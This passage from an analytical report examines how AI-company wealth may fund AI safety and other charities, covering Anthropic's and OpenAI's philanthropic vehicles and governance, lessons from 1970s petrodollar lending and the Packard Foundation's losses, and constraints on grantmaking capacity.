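The pools in the table of promises add up to about $429 billion. To reach $40 billion a year from them alone, every owner would have to keep their promise and a little over 9 per cent of the total would have to be paid out each year. At the 5 per cent rate that applies to private foundations, they would supply $21 billion a year, or about $18 billion if the founders gave only half of what they have pledged.

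The comparison is rough, because both projections can include donors outside these pools, such as OpenAI's employees and early investors in either company. Share prices may also rise. But Ransohoff's figure is for intended giving, and Berger assumed that both companies would list their shares, which so far only Anthropic has done. A planner who needs a yearly figure would do better to start with what the pools have paid and add money as it becomes available than to start at $40 billion and subtract.

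Some charities are already spending in expectation of the money. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has increased investment in its supply of mobile phones, which recipients need to receive transfers. In July Coefficient increased its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends charities in global health, to $1 billion, partly because it expected considerably more funding for such work. GiveDirectly's chief executive told the Associated Press he felt "cautious optimism".

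These examples also show that many causes will compete with safety for the money. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has said that at least one of Anthropic's founders will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. Neither projection includes an estimate of how much of the money will go to AI safety.

### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic set up the Public Benefit Fund as a limited liability company (LLC) that it wholly owns. An LLC can give to charities, invest in businesses or pay people directly, and its owner generally controls it. A charity registered under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, by contrast, must use its assets for charitable purposes and cannot return them to its founders.

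The company's reason is flexibility. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or distribute money directly to specific groups of people. It cites job disruption as one problem that may need bolder approaches than the company has tried. An ordinary charity would find it harder to make large-scale direct payments to people who have lost work, because it has to show that its recipients need help.

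That flexibility gives outsiders less assurance about where the money will go. The 846.8 million shares have moved from Anthropic to a company that Anthropic owns, so in economic terms they have not yet left the group. Anthropic has ruled out using them for lobbying or political donations. It has not yet disclosed who will run the fund, how they will choose recipients or when payments will begin, but it has said it will provide more detail on governance in the coming months. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how firmly the shares are committed to the public.

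None of the fund's announced examples is safety research. Anthropic says it keeps research on AI safety and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, within the company because it has commercial value as well as public benefit. That is a sensible reason to do the research, but it leaves a funding gap for outside groups that check Anthropic's models. The fund could still support them, since the announcement doesn't rule it out.

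### Who chooses Anthropic's board

Anthropic owns the fund, so power over it begins with the people who choose Anthropic's directors. The company has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one of them (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). The table follows the description in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

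| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Share of the company's profits or value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Investors, including the public | One vote per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company formed by the seven founders | 50.1 per cent of votes on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
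| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

The Public Benefit Fund also holds class N shares, according to Faisal, and Anthropic uses the same class to match its employees' gifts. These shares carry no votes, so owning 5 per cent of the company gives the fund no say in how the company behaves. When an unrelated buyer acquires class N shares, they generally become class A shares, which carry votes.

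Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company. On a hypothetical board of seven, the trust would choose four directors. The founders' single class F share carries a majority of the votes for the other three, so the founders could choose all three. Two founders already have seats: Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board.

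According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company created the trust because shareholders can normally elect, remove and sue directors, which pushes directors towards shareholders' financial interests. A board majority chosen by people who own no stock should find it easier to turn down a profitable plan that it considers dangerous.

The trust's power has limits. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) called the trust a "modest experiment" and noted that a supermajority of shareholders served as a check on the trustees, with the required majority growing over time. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and the trust to take over only when enough of them have left.

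If he is right, the trust is most useful when the founders and staff disagree. When they agree, the people who run the company could defeat the trust that is supposed to hold them to the company's public purpose. They could also have the most to lose from a lower share price, although the founders have promised to give away most of their stock.

Mowshowitz also thinks that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, with too little focus on AI safety. The choice of trustees partly supports this view. The filing lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees are meant to have expertise. But when Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, would join three existing trustees, it described their combined experience as covering global health, national security, law, policy and economics. Experience in security and law is still useful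 for judging a company that builds powerful AI, and trustees can hire technical advisers.

Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, makes a different complaint, that public investors can buy shares but will never be able to outvote the seven founders. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, says that founder control could protect long-term research from investors who want faster returns, but also leaves a few people in charge of decisions about safety and acceptable uses. Protection from impatient shareholders helps those who rely on the Public Benefit Fund only as long as the founders and the board want to spend the money on the public.

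Under their personal pledge, each of Anthropic's founders can decide alone when to give, how much and to whom. The pledge is the largest of Anthropic's four pools, at $118 billion, and the founders who control it also run the business.

### The OpenAI Foundation

A nonprofit owns part of OpenAI and controls it, whereas Anthropic owns its fund. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also has a stated public purpose, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's leaders said the change would make the foundation "one of the most well-resourced philanthropic organizations in the world".

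Of the OpenAI foundation's $167 billion, $140.2 billion was equity, a stake of about 26 per cent, and the other $26.8 billion was the estimated value of rights to more shares, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing. The stake has almost certainly gained value since then, because investors have valued OpenAI more highly in 2026.

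The foundation granted $41 million in 2025, or 0.02 per cent of its year-end assets. That percentage understates its pace, because it began the year with about $14 million and received its new stake only in October. In the eight months before December 2026 it approved $1 billion of grants and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report. Approving grants at that pace for a year would commit $1.5 billion, or about 0.9 per cent of the 2025 assets. If the OpenAI Foundation were a private foundation, which it is not, it would generally have to pay out about $8 billion a year.

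The OpenAI Foundation's board chooses its grants, and the foundation also appoints the company's directors. When the new structure took effect, most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, including Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. In September 2026 the foundation announced that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher, was joining its board.

The foundation legally controls OpenAI and is supposed to restrain it when safety requires, but nearly all of the foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's value. If it delayed a profitable model and investors cut their valuation of the company by 10 per cent, the foundation's equity would lose about $14 billion, more than 300 times what it granted in 2025. A Slashdot commenter touched on this difficulty by calling the foundation a "circular non profit" with "entirely theoretical money", controlled by the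 company. The commenter had the legal control backwards, and the several hundred million dollars of grants are real.

The trustees who choose most of Anthropic's board don't face this conflict, because the trust has no claim on the company's profits, but they also have no grants to make. The OpenAI Foundation owns the money, chooses who receives it and controls the company that supplies it. Its board could therefore move faster than the committees that governed the IMF's oil lending, but outsiders would have less chance to stop it from making a mistake.

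At least one more holding belongs in the count, though its size is not public. Dustin Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. A spokesperson told the New York Times that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who fund Coefficient Giving, moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from them personally. They have not named the nonprofit.

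## Checking a channel for the failures of the 1970s

A plan for AI money could repeat some of the mistakes behind the loans of the 1970s and avoid others. Five questions help to tell them apart:

1. Does the recipient owe fixed payments, which fall due whether or not its income arrives?
2. Do those who choose recipients gain from moving money fast?
3. Is money arriving faster than recipients can use it well?
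4. Would one shock hit funder and recipient together?
5. Can those who bear the losses overrule those who decide?

These questions are original to this report. No published work appears to treat the lending of the 1970s as a precedent for safety funding, so nobody has tested the questions on real grants.

### Published comparisons of petrodollars and AI

Most writers who compare oil money with AI focus on the dollar. *Turning the AI Revolution into Dollar Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the United States sell its best chips only to countries that agree to charge dollars for the AI services they export. Another CSIS article proposes pricing tokens, the units of data that AI models process, in dollars and letting firms trade token contracts on futures markets. Project Syndicate (2026) calls the petrodollar "a template, not a prophecy" and expects AI to strengthen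 demand for the dollar through ordinary commercial decisions, without a deal between governments. *本轮AI狂潮*, a Chinese article by 龙 that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, quotes Hung Tran of the Atlantic Council, who likens Asian technology companies to the oil exporters because they too earn dollars and invest them in American markets.

The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that pricing oil in dollars ever mattered as much as people claim, since a European importer can easily exchange euros for dollars. It thinks the way oil exporters managed their surplus money did matter at times. Their handling of it is also the part of the history that bears on safety funding.

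Two other articles come closer to the subject. An article in Prospect connects proposals for sharing AI wealth with sovereign wealth funds, which governments often set up to manage windfalls from commodities. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes the danger behind the fourth question, that a fall in AI shares would cut funding for checking AI, but does not mention oil.

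### Can a grant default?

A government that borrowed in the 1970s owed interest no matter how little its exports earned. The FDIC cites an estimate that about two-thirds of developing countries' debt had floating rates.

Someone could reasonably object that the precedent is irrelevant, because the crisis of 1982 was a debt crisis and grants, including gifts of stock, create no debt.

But an organisation that receives a large grant usually takes on obligations. It hires people, signs a lease and starts projects that last for years, and those costs continue if the funder does not renew the grant.

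American medical research shows how this can happen without lending. Between 1998 and 2003 Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of such research, from $13.6 billion to $27.1 billion. The increase surprised scientists, according to *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*. *The writing on the wall* says that decades of growth, ending with this doubling, led institutions to hire more investigators, build more laboratories and make salaries more dependent on NIH money.

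Then the budget stopped growing. *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators* reports that demand for grants by then far exceeded supply, and that applicants' success rates fell to historic lows between 2003 and 2013. The 2008 recession and the 2013 federal budget cuts worsened the shortage, but it had begun when the budget merely levelled off.

A hypothetical research group shows how large the unpaid bills could be. It spends $10 million a year, all from one funder, including $7 million on salaries and $1 million on rent. It has $3 million in the bank and three years left on its lease. If the funder stops and the group closes, it owes $1.75 million for three months' notice to staff and up to $3 million on the lease, which leaves it up to $1.75 million short.

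The group's staff and landlord would bear that loss, but only once. If the group had instead borrowed its $10 million budget at 16.8 per cent, the average LIBOR of 1981–82 plus a margin of 1 percentage point, and paid nothing, the debt would have doubled in about four and a half years. The group can also close, and its researchers can find other work, whereas Mexico still had to govern its population while it owed the banks.

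The objection is therefore right about the scale of the damage. A sudden stop in grants could waste years of work and drive trained people out of a field, but a failed grant leaves no compounding debt. The precedent applies in full only where a channel includes debts, for example if a fund lends to a safety organisation or guarantees its contract for computing power.

The lenders at least could not miss a default for long. A failed grant is easier to miss, because a research project can spend its whole budget on schedule and still achieve nothing. A funder therefore has to look for failures.

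### Rewards for moving money fast

Banks often counted the front-end fees on syndicated loans as income in the year they lent the money, long before anyone knew whether the borrower would repay. They also competed hard for customers. David Ibarra, Mexico's finance minister before Silva Herzog, recalled having "many bankers chasing me trying to lend me more money", according to Probe International. Mexico's debt almost doubled during his tenure. Probe International, a critic of the lending, claims that banks settled some very large loans within days, which would be far quicker than the two months Bond described as usual.

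The smaller banks in a syndicate often relied on the lead bank's judgment of the borrower, although the lead bank stood to earn a fee from the loan.

Gifts of stock carry little of this danger, because a foundation's staff usually earn a salary and no commission on grants. Donor-advised funds are more likely to pay out too slowly, since donors have usually received their tax deduction before they recommend any grants.

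A grantmaker can move too fast even without earning a fee. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, quickly became a major funder of work on AI risks and pandemics, then collapsed with the exchange in late 2022. Berger (2024) wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some of that era's funding.

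Speed can also be valuable. After the Hugging Face break-in, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI's premises with two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, according to TNW. Redwood could respond quickly because Coefficient had already funded it. This check depends on whether grantmakers gain pay, promotion or new donors by moving larger sums, and whether anyone later reviews how the grants turned out.

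### More money than a field can use

Of the five problems, this one may carry over most directly. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* predicts that the new money will arrive "faster than anyone can currently absorb". Drawing on Ransohoff's essay, it estimates that the money could support the equivalent of 100 GiveWells. It also describes the technology industry's record with windfalls as mixed.

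Research is especially hard to expand quickly. Berger and Favaloro's *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (2022) compares a charity that distributes bednets with one that looks for new malaria treatments. It uses invented figures for the good each dollar does, where 1 is the benefit of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

| Charity | First $10 million | Next $10 million | Average over $20 million |
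|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Malaria research | 2,000 | 500 | 1,250 |

The bednet charity can move on to a district with slightly less malaria. The research charity may have enough money to hire a dozen more scientists but be unable to find that many with the right skills. It still does more good per dollar on average, so a funder who looked only at averages would give it the second $10 million, although the money would do twice as much good if spent on bednets.

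Safety research has a similar shortage of specialists. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that governments' AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. A funder can look for signs of strain by comparing how fast a field's budget and workforce grow. If a hypothetical field's budget rises from $200 million to $600 million while the number of researchers rises from 1,000 to 1,400, funding per researcher rises from $200,000 to about $429,000. More computing power might justify the increase, but the same people could also be getting higher salaries, or funders could be accepting weaker projects.

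A fund that holds shares can wait more easily than a bank could in 1974, because it doesn't have to lend to cover interest owed to depositors. But waiting leaves the money exposed to changes in the share price, and work on urgent risks may lose its value if it comes late. Berger and Favaloro's rough model for global health supported spending 8 to 10 per cent of the remaining assets each year, well above the 5 per cent minimum for private foundations.

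### One shock for funder and recipient

Banks in the 1970s believed that lending to many countries spread their risk. According to Probe International, they estimated the chance of default much as an insurer estimates deaths. Insurers have records of millions of largely unrelated lives, but the banks had only about a hundred countries to go on, all dependent on the same financial conditions.

AI stock creates a similar link between donors. If AI shares fell, a fund that holds them would shrink, as would the fortunes of other AI donors and probably the companies' own giving. According to TNW, Ransohoff's projection of $37 billion a year assumes that donors spend 10 per cent of about $370 billion. If the stock fell by 60 per cent and donors still spent 10 per cent, they would spend about $15 billion a year.

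Coefficient had a smaller version of this problem in 2022. Its available assets fell by roughly half, largely because of a drop in Meta's share price, as Berger explains. The Future Fund collapsed the same year. Some of its recipients had already made decisions based on money that never came or that they later had to return. Coefficient helped some of them, but paused most new commitments in these areas until early 2023. It had expected the Future Fund to eventually grant tens of billions of dollars, a forecast Berger admits was badly wrong.

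The fall also affected recipients in other fields. Coefficient cut its planned funding for GiveWell's recommended charities from $500 million to $350 million, and GiveWell expected its other donors to give less too.

TNW argues that the case for auditing AI grows stronger when AI shares fall. That would be true if struggling companies cut their own safety work, but a fall might also come with slower progress in AI, which would give researchers more time. Computing power and skilled staff might become cheaper too. The need for safety funding could therefore rise or fall, while the money from AI stock would almost certainly shrink.

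### A fund that owns one company's stock

Suppose a fund has $10 billion in one AI company's stock and spends $500 million a year. If the stock falls by 60 per cent, the same spending takes a much larger share of the fund:

- before the fall: $500 million ÷ $10 billion = 5 per cent
- after the fall: $500 million ÷ $4 billion = 12.5 per cent

If the price stays flat after the fall, the fund can keep granting $500 million a year for eight years instead of 20. If the stock grows by 7 per cent a year, the fund runs out in the thirteenth year. Before the fall, the same growth would have covered the grants indefinitely. The fund could return to spending 5 per cent of its value a year, but that would mean cutting its annual grants from $500 million to $200 million.

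The fund could have protected itself by selling some or all of the stock and spreading the money across many investments. It could also have paid some grants in advance. The table assumes that other investments fall by 20 per cent if the AI stock falls by 60 per cent, and rise by 20 per cent if it doubles.

| Plan before the price changes | Left after the fall | $500 million as a share of what is left | Left if the stock doubles instead |
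|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all the stock | $4.0 billion | 12.5% | $20.0 billion |
| Sell half and diversify | $6.0 billion | 8.3% | $16.0 billion |
| Sell everything and diversify | $8.0 billion | 6.25% | $12.0 billion |
| Pay three years of grants in advance and keep the rest | $3.4 billion | Nothing due for three years, then 14.7% | $17.0 billion |

Even a diversified fund would probably lose something, because AI is now such a large part of the stock market. AI-related industries accounted for almost 20 per cent of foreign investors' American shares by June 2026, up from about 10 per cent in 2019, according to Bloomberg figures that 龙 reports. Selling $10 billion of one stock could also lower its price. If the fund received only $9 billion from the sale, a 20 per cent fall would leave it with $7.2 billion, and its grants would equal 6.9 per cent of that.

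Paying in advance takes $1.5 billion out of the stock before the fall, which saves $900 million if the recipients keep the money somewhere safe. They have three years to find other funders or shrink gradually, but the fund can no longer stop paying for a project that is going badly. If the price stays flat after the fall, the fund's grants in the fourth year take 14.7 per cent of what it has left, compared with 20 per cent for a fund that kept all its stock and paid each year. Both would still have to cut their grants soon.

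Something very close to this example happened to the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, which held mostly shares in Hewlett-Packard, the computer company David Packard co-founded. Its assets fell 63 per cent, from $13.1 billion in 1999 to $4.8 billion at the end of 2002, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cutting Its Losses* (2003). The Los Angeles Times article *Nonprofits Yet Another Victim of Dow Rout as Grants Drop Off* puts the foundation's grants for 2000 at $615 million. That was 4.7 per cent of its 1999 assets and would have been 12.8 per cent of what remained in 2002.

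Packard instead cut its grants budget by two-thirds and laid off 60 of its 160 staff. It honoured its existing multi-year grants, and in 2003 it expected to pay out 8.6 per cent of its assets, or about $410 million. Its budget for new grants was $200 million, so about half of that year's payments would go to grants it had already promised. Most of the cut therefore fell on new applicants and groups whose grants were ending.

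The damage depended partly on how much each group relied on Packard. A council that worked to protect Pacific fisheries lost 35 per cent of its budget and found few other funders, because many of them had lost money too, and companies had given 14.5 per cent less in 2001. A research group that studied government budgets was better prepared. It got 8 per cent of its budget from Packard, and its founder, Robert Greenstein, had already cut spending when he saw share prices falling, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Packard’s Spending Cuts Cause Budget Woes for a Budget Expert*.

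Cuts of this kind can also outlast the fall in prices because, as the Los Angeles Times notes, foundations generally base their grants on their investment returns over the previous one to three years. The Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation, which had invested in bonds and held no Microsoft shares, did well in the same period.

The Packard Foundation's finance chief pointed out that charities had also gained from the earlier rise in Hewlett-Packard's shares. That is a fair defence of holding the stock for a time, but many recipients had no reserves to get them through the bad years.

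Testing a plan against a 60 per cent fall does not mean predicting one. Furman (2026), in *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders*, thinks a market fall on the scale of the dot-com crash is unlikely. But Furman is discussing the whole stock market, and a single company's shares can fall much further.

### Who can overrule the funder

The people who lost most from the debt crisis had little control over the lending or the rescue. In *The great Latin America debt crisis*, Devlin and Ffrench-Davis call the 1980s a decade of "asymmetric adjustment". Debtor governments could refuse an agreement, but the workers who lost wages were not represented in the talks. The agricultural fund IFAD was a rare exception, because its recipients held a third of the votes from the start.

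The Packard Foundation's recipients had no such votes. In 2003 three of David Packard's daughters and a son-in-law held four of the 11 seats on the board. Before his death in 1996, Packard wrote encouraging the trustees to keep his company's stock, and they followed his wishes. They didn't decide to halve the holdings until the summer of 2002, when the stock had lost most of its value. By then the foundation was ending a programme that had spent more than $20 million on science teaching at 30 Native American colleges, which had few other donors to turn to.

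AI money has the same weakness. Berger describes Coefficient as an adviser, since it recommends grants but Moskovitz and Tuna ultimately control the money. The OpenAI Foundation's board has more power over its grants, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that other nonprofits have raised concerns about its independence and accountability.

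It is harder to decide who should be able to overrule these funders. The recipient's staff lose their jobs if a safety grant ends early, but if safety work fails and an AI system does serious harm, the loss could fall on people who have never heard of the grant. Recipients with a veto might protect their own jobs by keeping weak projects going, which would do little for the public.

An independent trustee with a narrower power may work better. The trustee could order a fund to sell stock, or stop it from breaking a promise to recipients, but would not choose the grants. At Packard in 1999, someone with that power could have protected far more of the grants than a recipient with one vote on the board could have.

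## Giving grants for safety research

Philanthropists already pay for safety research mainly through grants, so a donor with AI wealth can use an existing channel. The donor still has to work out how much money the field can use, who should pick the recipients, how long grants should last, how to keep recipients independent, and what happens if the money stops.

### How much the field gets and how much it can use

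Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Manifund, a website where donors fund small projects in public, also tracks the larger funders. The table's figures, in millions of dollars, come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Many are Manifund's best guesses.

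| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff working on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 18 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 10 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 | 11 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | 140 |

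The totals exclude spending by governments and AI companies, and they include some money twice, such as Coefficient's grants to other funders on the list.

On these figures Coefficient's share falls from 72 per cent in 2025 to 54 per cent in 2026. But the OpenAI Foundation has not published a list of its safety grants, and Longview has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target. If the foundation gave nothing to safety this year and Longview gave only as much as it did in 2025, Coefficient's share would be 68 per cent.

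Roughly 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, about 600 of them on technical research. The total was about 400 in 2022, so the workforce grew by around 40 per cent a year. If it grows at that rate again in 2026 while funding more than triples, funding per person will rise from about $515,000 to $1.2 million.

A jump like that can be a sign of strain, but part of it comes from how funders count multi-year grants. Coefficient's latest grant to Redwood Research covers two years, and its grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three. Some of the money also pays for computing power, and AI companies pay many safety researchers directly.

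PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, modelled what could happen when Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation begin to give on a large scale. In the central scenario, the money available for safety rises from $410 million in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field can use only $920 million of it well. About $20 billion piles up by the end of 2032, and the field can't use the full yearly amount until 2033.

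The model's figure for safety funding in 2025, $220 million, is too low. Coefficient alone committed $351 million that year, and it already expects to commit more this year than the model's limit for the whole field in 2028. Even with a higher starting point, the field still could not usefully spend all the money on offer. Applying the model's 4.2-fold growth between 2025 and 2028 to Manifund's figure of $566 million would give about $2.4 billion of useful spending in 2028, little more than a third of the money on offer.

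The size of the gap also depends heavily on guesses about the donors. PierreChuzeville estimates that a change of one percentage point in the founders' stake in Anthropic changes yearly safety funding by about $326 million. A donor can rely on the direction of this result but not on the amounts.

### What limits growth

Coefficient says its main constraint is staff time. Muehlhauser (2026) wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker on its AI teams would probably move more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money usually sits in an account for another year. Coefficient often hires fewer people than it planned to, and it extended the deadline for that hiring round because too few people had applied.

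A reader who had helped to choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this hard to believe. The reader named five organisations that could use another $10 million, including METR, and asked why Coefficient did not simply fund them. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why a good one might still be short of money:

- It wants funders other than Coefficient.
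- It would use the extra money well, but less well than other groups would.
- Nobody at Coefficient has had time to review it again.

Muehlhauser added that many of the new staff would look for gaps in the field and recruit founders to fill them, which takes far more time per dollar than answering applications. That is a fair reply, but it means the shortage depends partly on how Coefficient chooses to work. Coefficient moves about $13 million per AI safety staff member. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which tries to fill urgent gaps quickly, expects to move $40 million with about one staff member. Neither funder seems to have published a comparison of the results, which would show whether the extra staff time is worth it.

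Coefficient Giving has also sped up its grantmaking. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after first talking with Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, Coefficient approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. It says it puts impact ahead of giving money away and will keep turning down good proposals. But with fewer people checking each grant, more mistakes could get through.

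Coefficient sees more promising projects than people to work on them, and Muehlhauser describes important gaps that have attracted no good applications. Smaller funders have the opposite problem, with more good applications than money. grantmaking.ai, a programme run by Manifund, received 581 applications for $1 million in 2026. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the money paid for only 33 projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million of grants in its main round, more than twice the top of its estimated range.

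These findings fit together if the field has plenty of small projects but few people who can found and run a large organisation. A donor would then find a use for $50,000 much more easily than for $50 million.

Experienced supervisors are probably scarce too, though the evidence is thin. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes finding a mentor as a frequent obstacle for new researchers. MATS, a Coefficient grantee, pairs them with experienced researchers and reports that 80 per cent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. That figure is encouraging, but it covers only people who found a place. Coefficient faces a similar limit in its own hiring, because it can recruit grantmakers straight from university but only as many as its senior staff can manage.

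If a field has 200 people who can supervise and each can take on two newcomers a year, it can train 400 a year, whatever its budget. More money helps only if it frees supervisors from other work or attracts experienced people from elsewhere. Coefficient is encouraging its grantees to pay higher salaries for this reason.

### The grantmakers

Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research. They range from $12,000 to $160 million. The largest is for Resolution, a new AI alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Moskovitz and Tuna were expected to supply about $1 billion for Coefficient's AI grants in 2026, but they cannot keep increasing their giving forever. In remarks published by Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, Tuna said the couple were approaching "a spend-down rate", which would eventually use up their fortune.

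Coefficient Giving therefore wants other donors. It advises large donors for free, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports. It directed more than $200 million from them in 2025, across all its causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, mainly advises rich donors, who make the final decision on the grants it recommends. It also runs its own funds, which are open to donors who give more than $100,000. It directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice its total for the year before.

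In October 2025 Coefficient Giving admitted that it and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, supplied "a concentrated share" of safety philanthropy. It said other funders could correct its blind spots. For example, it said it had been slow to see that progress in AI was making technical safety research more valuable, and was glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund had already paid for some. It also told donors that it could usually find them grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones Good Ventures was making, partly because Good Ventures avoided some areas. Coefficient was trying to attract donors at the time, so that ratio deserves more caution than the admission.

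Many of Coefficient's grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. If a group limits its largest funder to a share *s* of its budget, each dollar from elsewhere lets it accept this much from that funder:

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)

If Coefficient's share of a group's funding is limited to 50 per cent, each dollar from another donor brings in a dollar from Coefficient, or 67 cents if the limit is 40 per cent. But Coefficient supplies more than half of the field's money, so other funders would have to give more before every group could stay below half.

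### One large grantmaker, several, or individual donors

In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026) argues that donors should build up rivals to Coefficient. A single member of Coefficient's staff can currently decide whether an organisation survives, and Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think. One funder's blind spots and scandals can also become the whole field's. Lewars runs a firm that advises donors, and acknowledges a conflict of interest.

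Lewars also thinks that one grantmaker can rarely judge both $100 million and $100,000 grants well. In September, Coefficient handed some of its small grants, those for people changing careers, to BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers to the field. BlueDot also makes grants of up to $20,000 for small projects and decides on them in five days on average.

New grantmakers would compete for the same few experienced staff and would probably make worse decisions at first. They might also fund harmful projects that every other funder had turned down, because a project needs only one backer. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse.

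Suppose each funder has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly backing a particular harmful project and a 40 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a particular good one. If *n* funders decide independently, the chances are:

- harmful project finds a backer: 1 − 0.9ⁿ
- good project finds none: 0.4ⁿ

| Funders | Harmful project finds a backer | Good project finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% |
| 3 | 27% | 6% |
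| 5 | 41% | 1% |
| 15 | 79% | Almost 0% |

The right number of funders depends on how much damage a bad grant can do. If the worst outcome is a useless paper, more funders are clearly better. If a project could help someone build a dangerous system, a funder should ask the others before paying for it. Lewars expects fewer than fifteen funders of Coefficient's size and wants them to share their opinions of projects. That would help them catch harmful projects, though it could also spread a mistaken opinion about a good one.

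Real funders are also less independent than the ones in the table. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, originally funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million in its 2026 main round. Moskovitz also offered about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform where part-time evaluators recommend grants. Donors who spread their money across Coefficient and these two funds would get three sets of judgments, but all three funders would lose funding if Moskovitz stopped giving.

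The new procedures have also had problems. The head of the organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds said the 2026 process had caused "confusion and uncertainty" and delays, and that it had not passed on some of the grants its evaluators recommended. Lightcone Commons charges a fee of 5 per cent on top of its grants, keeping 3 per cent and giving 2 per cent to evaluators. The full fee would come to $2.25 million on the $45 million it expects to move in its first round. The platform lowers or waives the fee for some funders, but a fee that grows with the amount moved rewards moving more money, as the front-end fees on syndicated loans did. Charging a fixed price for each application reviewed would remove most of that incentive.

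Individual donors can act without a committee, and some know technical people whom a large grantmaker would miss. But they also have little time, and David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that many very rich people give little at first because they are busy. If Anthropic's employees all solve this by following Coefficient's advice, the field will gain hundreds of donors but hardly any more people deciding which work to fund.

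A large donor could reasonably split most of the money between two or three grantmakers with different staff and main funders, and keep a small part for projects the donor knows well.

### How long a grant should last

A research group that hires people for three years on a one-year grant is in much the same position as the banks that funded eight-year loans with three-month deposits.

Coefficient's largest recent grants last two or three years. Redwood is getting more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI is getting $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient had given it in the previous four. BlueDot received $25.6 million over three years in 2025. BlueDot's own grants for new projects last only 6 to 12 months, which makes sense when nobody yet knows whether the project will work.

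Even a three-year grant gives staff little protection if the funder decides on renewal in the last month. If it decides at the end of the second year, they always have at least a year's warning, but the funder can no longer stop quickly when the work disappoints.

A recipient should also budget only for grants it has in writing. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, once announced it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety, but Manifund found little sign of the money. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant to John Wentworth because it objected to his public statements. Wentworth had already received an early payment, but the donors would not pay the rest.

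### When AI companies' staff pay the people who test them

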